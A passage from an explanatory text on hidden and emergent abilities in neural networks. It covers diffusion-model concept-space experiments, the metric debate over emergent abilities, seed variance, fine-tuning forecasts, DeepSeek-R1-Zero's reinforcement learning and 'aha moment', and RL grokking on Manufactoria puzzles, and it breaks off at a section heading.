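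Howe also tried a general signal that used no labels and no knowledge of the task. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, far more than anything else in the study. In a follow-up test with predictions fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on networks that never generalised, and it responded mostly to Howe's changes to the training method.

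## Abilities that existed before the tests showed them

A network can make a lot of progress on a task before its test score improves, as the modular-addition circuit did. If the score stays near zero, the ability may be absent, partly formed but not enough for the network to succeed, or present but not *elicited*, meaning the network could do the task but the test doesn't get it to. If the ability is absent, the network needs more training, but if it is present, anyone who finds a better prompt can use it immediately.

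### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a network that had an ability for some time before ordinary prompts brought it out. The network was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. Its pictures were 32 pixels wide, and each showed a single circle. Each prompt was a short list of numbers specifying the circle's colour and size.

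The training set contained 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, the network had to learn that colour and size are separate and then combine them in a new way.

The researchers trained a second network to judge the colour and size of each picture. At each checkpoint, they asked the first network for small blue circles and plotted how often the colour was right against how often the size was right. They call this graph *concept space*. A network that always draws small blue circles on request is in the top right corner.

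On its way to that corner, the network first drew something close to a kind of circle it had already learned to draw. If the training pictures had a strong contrast between red and blue, it got the colour right first and drew large blue circles. If the contrast in size was stronger, it drew small red ones. Then its path turned sharply towards the corner.

Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already combine colour and size at this turn, and only failed to respond properly to the prompt. They tested this on saved checkpoints with two interventions:

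- **Overprompting.** They asked for an exaggerated blue. If the blue circles in training were typically 40% red, 40% green and 60% blue, the prompt might specify 5%, 5% and 95%.
- **Latent intervention.** They changed the network's internal representation of the prompt, h, by adding some "blue" and removing some "large":

  h′ = h + αh(blue) − βh(large)

In all five runs, both interventions produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts began to work reliably at about step 8,000 in some runs and failed in the others. So even in the successful runs, the model had the ability for about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts could reveal it. A full run of 20,000 steps took around 20 minutes on one chip, so this gap lasted about two minutes.

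The researchers had more chances to succeed with the interventions than with an ordinary prompt, since they tried five shades of blue and 16 combinations of α and β. But the same search had little success before step 6,000, and two different interventions started working at about the same time in every run, so the extra attempts can't fully explain the result.

In another experiment, the researchers took the part that converts the prompt into internal activity from the final network of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. The modified checkpoints drew small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting with those from about the time the interventions began to work. The network therefore seems to have spent the last 2,000 steps mostly learning to interpret the prompt.

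The gap can be much longer. When the team trained the same kind of model on photographs of faces and left out women with hats, ordinary prompts still failed to produce them after 2,000,000 steps. Interventions started to work at around 500,000 steps, so the ability was hidden for the last three quarters of the run, about 18 of its 24 hours.

Incomplete descriptions can also hide an ability. In one experiment, researchers left the colour out of half the prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue triangles, which the network had never seen. Overprompting worked every time after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. This might matter for real training data, because captions often leave out obvious details, such as the colour of a red strawberry.

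These experiments are much simpler than most real cases. Each involved two concepts with two values each, and the researchers knew which combination was missing and which way to push the network. Nobody has a list of these for a large language model. Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden abilities. They also argue that the ability appears suddenly even inside the network, in contrast to the gradual progress found in grokking. The evidence for sudden appearance is weaker, because they measured when the interventions succeeded but didn't work out the mechanism, which could have formed gradually.

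### When all five digits must be right

A strict scoring rule can also keep a score flat while a model improves. This possibility became important in a debate about *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that are present in larger models but not in smaller ones, so nobody can predict them just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The debate mostly concerns jumps between models of different sizes, but the same argument applies to checkpoints from a single run.

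Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Suppose a model must produce an answer with L digits and gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

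For five-digit answers, the two scores look very different:

| Chance that each digit is right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A model whose accuracy per digit rises from 10% to 50% has learned a lot, but its score barely moves on a test that requires all five digits of a sum to be right. When accuracy per digit rises from 70% to 99%, that score rises from 17% to 95%. The formula behind these figures assumes that the digits are independent, but one wrong carry can spoil the next digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, and the formula still gives curves that look like the published ones.

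Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets 30% of digits right gets about one whole answer in 400 right, so on a 100-question test it has a 78% chance of scoring zero.

The researchers tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same answers by roughly how many digits were wrong, performance improved steadily with size. On a much bigger test, even the score for fully correct answers was no longer flat, because the small models occasionally got an entire answer right.

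Multiple-choice questions can create a jump in another way. If a model's probability for the right answer out of two rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The *Brier score*, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 100%, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to this score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps they had identified disappeared.

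They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple-choice marking and exact match. This doesn't show that 92% of the jumps were illusions, because most of the models' answers weren't available for rescoring.

The argument that smooth improvement per word can produce an apparent jump in ability works best for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends it to tests in which a model succeeds if each correct word is among its top few guesses.

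According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei replied that the earlier reports were sound because in arithmetic only the right answer matters. He has a point, since a calculator that gets four out of five digits right is useless. But accuracy on individual digits is still useful for predicting what next year's model will do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

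### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

Some jumps in performance remain when researchers change how they score the tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still found that performance stayed flat before rising. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until this loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the score was continuous.

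Differences between training runs explain some of these jumps. Most published curves use one model of each size, but the result also depends on the random *seed*, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even though only the seed differed.

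As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing a failure followed by a success, and could easily mistake this for a threshold. The very smallest models never succeeded, so there was a real threshold too, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

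The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover these results. Each model either had the ability or didn't, while the chance of a model getting it changed smoothly.

Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the team took a trained model with half a billion weights (Qwen2.5-0.5B), reset its last layers to random values and trained it further. They made 80 versions for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most versions scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The group near zero hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so its scores are a poor measure of those models' knowledge. Resetting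 the last layers is also only a rough substitute for separate training runs.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one task, a number sequence appeared twice in the prompt and the model had to finish the second copy. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but at different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did.

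The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1% of training. The model only had to predict one word or number, so the jump could not have come from multiplying the probabilities of several digits.

The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model. A transformer contains many *attention heads*, which determine how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. The researchers copied the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint therefore had most of what it needed for the task, but its attention heads didn't yet weight the earlier words correctly.

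Howe found a similar state in OLMo-2, a public language model. After training on 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the model had formed the part that links each word to the one before it, but it couldn't copy repeated text. It was able to do so by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. However, the false alarms in Howe's artificial languages showed that finding one part of an ability doesn't mean the rest will follow.

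### Fine-tuning as an early look

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in ability using models that hadn't yet shown it. They used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model or a checkpoint a little more on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing earlier in pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and with more fine-tuning data this happened even earlier.

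The method uses this shift to make a forecast:

1. Take several checkpoints of a small model that still performs at about the level of guessing.
2. Fine-tune copies of each one on different amounts of task data, D.
3. For each amount, estimate the pretraining loss E at which performance starts to improve.
4. Fit the curve E = k(log D)^a + C, and extrapolate it down to the handful of examples that the prompt contains.

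The team fitted the curve to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. When they used all the 3-billion checkpoints, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Test | Task | Training computation at the jump, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
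|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions on many academic subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

These forecasts are useful but do not reach very far ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's predictions, which covered a 1,000-fold increase in computation but concerned abilities that had already begun to appear. The results were also a bit uneven, as one forecast on GSM8K narrowly missed even though an earlier one, based on weaker models, had succeeded.

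The researchers made one forecast whose answer they didn't know. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) groups the method with PassUntil, which samples answers from a model until one passes. PassUntil can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero, and researchers have used it to predict the performance of larger models from that of smaller ones. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that only 39% of the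 cases they examined closely followed a linear trend, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such jumps more predictable.

### How to tell the three cases apart

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already has or speeds up a change that was still to come. The same uncertainty affects the debate over whether RL adds new abilities. A single test can't settle this, but several together can narrow it down. The table shows what one would expect from a checkpoint with a flat score:

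| Test | Ability absent | Partly formed | Present but not elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give partial credit and allow many more attempts | No better than guessing | Often better than guessing | May not help |
| Change the prompt or internal activity without supplying the missing skill | Fails | Mostly fails | Succeeds |
| Fine-tune it briefly, and do the same to a much earlier checkpoint | Both learn slowly | The later one learns faster | The later one succeeds after very few examples |
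| Transplant one part from a later checkpoint | Fails | Succeeds if that part was missing | Succeeds if that part interprets the prompt |

The comparison with an earlier checkpoint matters because fine-tuning can itself teach the task. Suppose 50 examples bring one checkpoint to 90% accuracy. If they do the same for a checkpoint from near the start of training, the examples probably taught the task. If the earlier checkpoint stays at zero, the later one must already have had something the earlier one lacked. Fine-tuning on questions from an unrelated subject in the same format would also help. If this alone raises the score, the model probably just hadn't learned how to answer, like the Qwen models that scored near zero.

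Changing the prompt can also give ambiguous evidence of a hidden ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that language models got much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. But working step by step also makes the task easier, because the model can write down intermediate results. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model could already add large numbers without written working. Park's interventions are less ambiguous in this respect, since the researchers never showed the network a small blue circle.

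A failed attempt at elicitation is weaker evidence than a successful one. One success shows that the ability is there, but an intervention that Park and colleagues didn't try might have worked before step 6,000. Developers can try new prompts and brief fine-tuning while a model is still training, but a transplant requires a checkpoint from after the jump, so it can only help them work out later what had been missing.

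## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned by trial and error in about 200 hours

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that DeepSeek trained by RL to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In about 200 hours, its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write "wait" and go back over its work, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was developing new ways of reasoning. Other researchers then found the same habit in the model DeepSeek had started from, so this ability may also have existed before the tests showed it.

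### Rewards for the answer, not the reasoning

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, meaning one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero had a big head start over AlphaZero, which began with random weights.

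Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples before RL. DeepSeek skipped this stage because the team suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. In the prompt, the team told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags.

The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek used fixed rules for both parts to avoid reward hacking, and neither part depended on how the model reasoned.

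### How GRPO compares answers

The training method was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The top line is the same push as in the noughts-and-crosses example, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose one of the 16 answers is right and earns 1, the others earn 0, and all of them use the tags correctly, so the format reward can be ignored. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. Then

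right answer: (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.9

wrong answer: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When only a few of the model's 16 answers to a question are right, training strongly reinforces them, which helps the model learn from questions it can barely solve. But if all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, the model learns nothing from the question.

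The older method, PPO, evaluates answers with the help of a critic, like the one that guided Ace's training. For a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the model. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average score, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change at once. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 training steps, so its weights changed while it was still training on those answers. GRPO compares how likely each answer is under the new and old weights and caps the effect of large differences. It also applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

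### The run

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers and went through the set of questions 1.6 times. This took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, equivalent to more than 11 years on a single chip. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the cost of training the base model.

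The competition was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is for high-school students. The final 77.9% is the average success rate of single attempts (DeepSeek's first preprint gave 71.0%). When the researchers took the model's most common answer from several attempts, it scored 86.7%.

The base model could have seen some of the AIME problems, since its training data ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with the test questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 high-school olympiad, which was held after the cutoff, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for scores this high.

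After this training, R1-Zero's answers were still hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which its reward didn't penalise. DeepSeek added further training stages to produce the more polished DeepSeek-R1.

### Easy and hard problems

DeepSeek also tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a collection with five levels of difficulty. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%.

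An engineer who tested the model only on easy problems would have seen a plateau for most of the run. The hardest problems showed the largest gain in percentage points, but the error rate shrank by about the same proportion on levels 4 and 5. It fell from 22% to 5% on level 4 and from 45% to 10% on level 5, in both cases to a little under a quarter of its starting value.

GRPO itself is one reason for the plateau on easy problems. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will be right about 44% of the time (0.95^16), and in those cases the model would learn nothing from the question.

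### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes part of an answer from an intermediate version of the model. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions to an equation with nested square roots. After some algebra, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts rechecking its work from the beginning. It repeats the same first steps, and the excerpt stops before the model reaches an answer, so the example doesn't show whether rechecking helped.

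DeepSeek describes the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait", but the use of reflective words as a group rose gradually. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and the count of these words grew to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

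The gradual rise in reflective words is hard to interpret because the answers also got longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to both the base model and R1-Zero. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, a five- to sevenfold rise might mean they were no more common relative to the length of the text. But DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether it corrected for length, and its count may come from different questions.

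The spike in "wait" may be related to an increase in the maximum answer length. Until step 8,200, an answer could be at most 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek then doubled the limit, and says that accuracy and answer length both jumped as a result. It doesn't say that the change caused the spike in "wait", which is an inference from the timing, but a plausible one. An answer that hits the limit before it gives a result earns no reward for accuracy, so the old limit would have discouraged the longest rechecking. With the new limit, more of those answers could finish and earn the reward.

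The timing doesn't settle whether the new limit caused the spike. The model was already using "wait" occasionally thousands of steps earlier, and spikes "after step 8,000" could have started slightly before the change. Someone with the checkpoints could test this by continuing training from step 8,000 with the old limit. If the spike disappeared, that would show that the seemingly spontaneous discovery depended on a setting the engineers had changed.

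### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers contained self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" when it found a useful identity.

The researchers counted such cases by combining a keyword search with the judgement of another language model. They left "wait" out of the keywords because it caused too many false positives, so their count doesn't show how often the base model used the word. DeepSeek could be right that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, even though rechecking was not new. R1-Zero did reflect more often than its base model.

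Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer answers are a sign of better reasoning. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's push by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.26, each token gets a push of −0.0026 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00026 in a 1,000-token one. Wrong answers can therefore get a milder penalty per token by being longer. Among right answers, short ones get a stronger push per token.

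The researchers removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its answers grew less, and its wrong answers were considerably shorter than with ordinary GRPO. Its test performance did not suffer.

This bias probably explains only part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers. It should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, but both became about eight times longer. The comparison is imperfect because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are harder on average, and harder questions need longer answers. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* also treats each answer as a whole and doesn't show a division by length, so it's unclear how much the bias affected this run.

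### Attempts to reproduce it

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero's training questions came from unknown sources, so outsiders can't repeat the run exactly. Many groups have tried the same approach on smaller models. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that most of these groups saw self-reflection after RL. But one group found it before RL began, and another group's model learned to correct itself without saying things like "wait".

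These replications can make RL look more powerful than it is, because the score before training depends heavily on the prompt. Many used Qwen2.5 models. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B DeepSeek's prompt, it scored 0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems. Given only the question, it scored 69%. After 27 hours of RL on eight chips, with a third prompt, it scored 80%. The gain is therefore either 80 points or 11, depending on the starting prompt. This is less of a concern for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek-V3-Base responded well to DeepSeek's prompt. Researchers separately debate whether RL adds new abilities at all.

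*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced where the word "wait" comes from, using 18 runs in which RL started directly from a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The exception, a model with 4 billion weights, reached 0.29. The researchers suspect that this model's pretraining data may have included reasoning with "wait" in it.

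They also followed models that learned the word in other ways:

| Model and stage of training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: RL from a base without "wait" | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B: later pretraining, with reasoning examples | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: RL from the finished base | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
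| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: RL after fine-tuning on examples with "wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

In these models, "wait" nearly always came from the training text, and RL then made it more or less common depending on the details. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO for 400 steps, "wait" became slightly rarer. In the experiment in the last row of the table, they first taught a model to use the word, and RL then removed it completely. The model's answers also got much shorter, but "wait" also disappeared in a control run with a higher length limit.

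The largest model in these RL runs had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. Still, DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a lot of written-out reasoning, and the model sometimes wrote "wait" before RL. Most likely, R1-Zero got the word from this base model and RL made it more common. To confirm this, someone would have to measure how often the base model used it.

### Does rechecking help?

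Comparing answers with and without reflection can be misleading, since a model may reflect more on difficult questions. Liu and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They sampled 100 more answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This is roughly what one would expect if reflection made little difference to accuracy, though reflection might still have helped the model explore during training.

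d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of an answer. They trained small models with GRPO and tested them every 50 steps, with GPT-4o as the judge of whether a shift had occurred. On MATH-500, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights shifted in only 2.65% of its answers. It was right in 14.4% of the answers with a shift and 32.7% of those without. When the researchers controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so much of it came from shifts being more common on hard problems. The remaining gap doesn't prove that shifts do harm, since a model may change strategy because its first attempt is already failing.

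Shifts did not become more helpful later in training. But training improved this model by only four points, from 31% to 35%, while R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME. The study therefore can't rule out that a model would learn to recheck effectively with much more RL.

When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told the model to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. The model could often fix its mistakes when prompted, although its spontaneous changes of strategy seldom helped. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

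Other work suggests that "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to give its answer at each point in its reasoning, and found that many uses of "wait" occurred near a sudden jump in that probability. The word tended to introduce a new idea before the jump and a check of an answer already reached after it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes the information that such a word carries from correcting a mistake. A model might notice a problem and write "wait" but still not know how to fix it.

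### What word counts can track

Counting words is a good way to find out when a model's style changed, and it takes so little computation that engineers could do it for every answer at every training step. To interpret the change, they also need to correct for answer length, measure the base model and record any settings that changed during the run.

But a word count is a poor measure of how well a model reasons. Open-Reasoner-Zero became far more accurate while almost never using "wait". In the run where RL removed the word, accuracy nearly doubled, but an engineer who tracked only "wait" might have thought the model was losing its ability to reason.

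Researchers can instead have another language model look for the behaviour itself. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to label answers for backtracking, checking, setting subgoals and going through cases. This can detect rechecking that uses none of the expected words, but the model's labels can be wrong too. Kou and colleagues had a panel of annotators label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after RL. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second model's labels showed a rise, as the panel's did.

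Kou and colleagues also tested directly whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to mistakes. They gave it the first part of a solution, either correct or with an arithmetic error added, and let it continue. After RL, the share of cases in which "wait" appeared within two sentences rose from 47.1% to 73.7% when there was an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% when there was none.

How much a single "wait" reveals depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose that one step in 20 contains an error. After RL, the share of "waits" that follow a real error would be

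(0.05 × 0.737) ÷ (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 13%

Before RL, about 11% of the alarms would be correct. The word became a more sensitive alarm after RL, but seven out of eight alarms would still be false.

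## A language model that went from no solutions to nearly all

DeepSeek's model could already solve some competition problems before RL began, so its training had successes to reinforce from the start. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion weights, had never solved in their tests. The model solved hardly any of them for about 450 training steps, then abruptly learned to solve nearly all of them.

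Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it differs from the earlier cases. During their plateau, the small arithmetic networks failed only on new examples, while this model also failed on the puzzles it was trained on.

### The puzzles

Manufactoria is a computer game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, such as BRRB for blue, red, red, blue. The factory has only two kinds of working part. A *puller* removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to determine which way the robot goes. A *painter* adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that has nowhere to go or circles forever.

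In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if a certain sequence appears anywhere on its tape. For the sequence BRRR, the factory has to keep track of how much of the sequence it has just seen:

| Seen so far | If the next colour is B | If the next colour is R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | Go to "B" | Stay here |
| B | Stay here | Go to "BR" |
| BR | Go back to "B" | Go to "BRR" |
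| BRR | Go back to "B" | Accept |

Before training, the model answered this puzzle with a factory that rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could work only for tapes that begin with BRRR. The model also wrongly wrote that its factory would accept BBRRR. After training, it produced the design in the table, with extra parts for yellow and green.

Sun and colleagues give several reasons why the model can't have memorised the answers. Players' solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles instead of reusing the game's. In a blog post, they add that the language has no ordinary control flow or rich data structures, so common programming tricks are of little use.

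This is convincing as far as memorised answers go. But the underlying idea, a machine whose state records its progress through a sequence, is a standard topic in computer science. The model described the idea in its failed answer but couldn't turn it into a working factory in an unfamiliar language.

### The training run

The researchers used 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The untrained model solved none, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. In each training step, the model wrote 16 factories for each of 48 puzzles, and a program ran all 768 factories on a set of test tapes.

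The obvious reward is 1 for a factory that handles every tape correctly and 0 for any other. With this reward alone, training made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, so a factory that handled six out of ten tapes correctly received 0.6. The model began to improve, but the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of factories were fully correct.

A likely reason is that bad factories can earn a lot of partial credit. If seven tapes out of ten don't contain the sequence, a factory that rejects every robot earns 0.7. Partial credit therefore leads the model towards factories that look reasonable, but gives it only a weak incentive to get the last few tapes right.

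After this warm-up, the researchers switched the model back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct factories stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model solved every puzzle in the test, where it had solved none at the start.

According to Sun and colleagues, 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, the 450 steps would have taken about 32 hours, during which the model wrote about 346,000 factories.

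The team also tried to make the jump come earlier. Saving correct factories and reusing them in training when the same puzzle came up again did this, but the rise afterwards was slower. Also showing the model which tapes its factory had got wrong, and letting it continue its answer, brought the jump forward too but made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution after reading the feedback.

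### Repeats, failures and transfer

Sun and colleagues saw a long plateau followed by a jump in three other runs. One used the same model on REGEX, a family of Manufactoria puzzles in which the whole tape must match a pattern. Another used it on BouncingSim, where the model writes a program that predicts the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The third used Nemotron-14B, a different model with 14 billion weights, on the HAS puzzles.

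These runs make it less likely that the jump was a quirk of one model or puzzle. However, the model could already solve some REGEX and BouncingSim problems before training, so those runs didn't start from zero. The published settings also list only one random seed. Zhao and colleagues found that the seed alone could determine whether a small network learned to add, so it would be useful to know how often the jump happens across seeds and how much the 450-step figure varies.

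In the REGEX run, the model's performance collapsed when training continued after the jump. An engineer who tested only the final checkpoint could have concluded that the model had never learned the task.

Warm-up with partial credit also failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory must add colours to the *front* of the tape. The painter can only add colours at the end, so the factory has to move the rest of the tape round behind them. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, but the share of fully correct factories stayed at zero.

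A model can also get started by training on easier puzzles first. The researchers trained the model on three basic families, then on one intermediate family, and finally on HAS. With REGEX as the intermediate family, the model mastered HAS. With COMPR, in which the factory reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with another number, the model made little progress on HAS. The two intermediate families are about equally difficult, but REGEX also involves finding patterns, so it would have been hard to choose the right one from difficulty scores alone.

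To study transfer, the team trained the model on 6,000 of the simplest BouncingSim problems. These covered six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container, a moving container or several balls. The success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The researchers then tried the model on other problems:

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
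| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two of the skills combined | 60–70% |
| Special set-ups in which the ball repeats its path exactly | Near zero |

The model had almost never solved the combined problems before, so it did more than memorise the training problems. Sun and colleagues think combining skills is easier in programming than in mathematics because a program can often just include both pieces of code. Transfer was weak when a problem needed a new kind of solution. These tests don't show whether the HAS skill transfers, because the researchers ran them only on bouncing balls.

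### Why pass/fail training stalls

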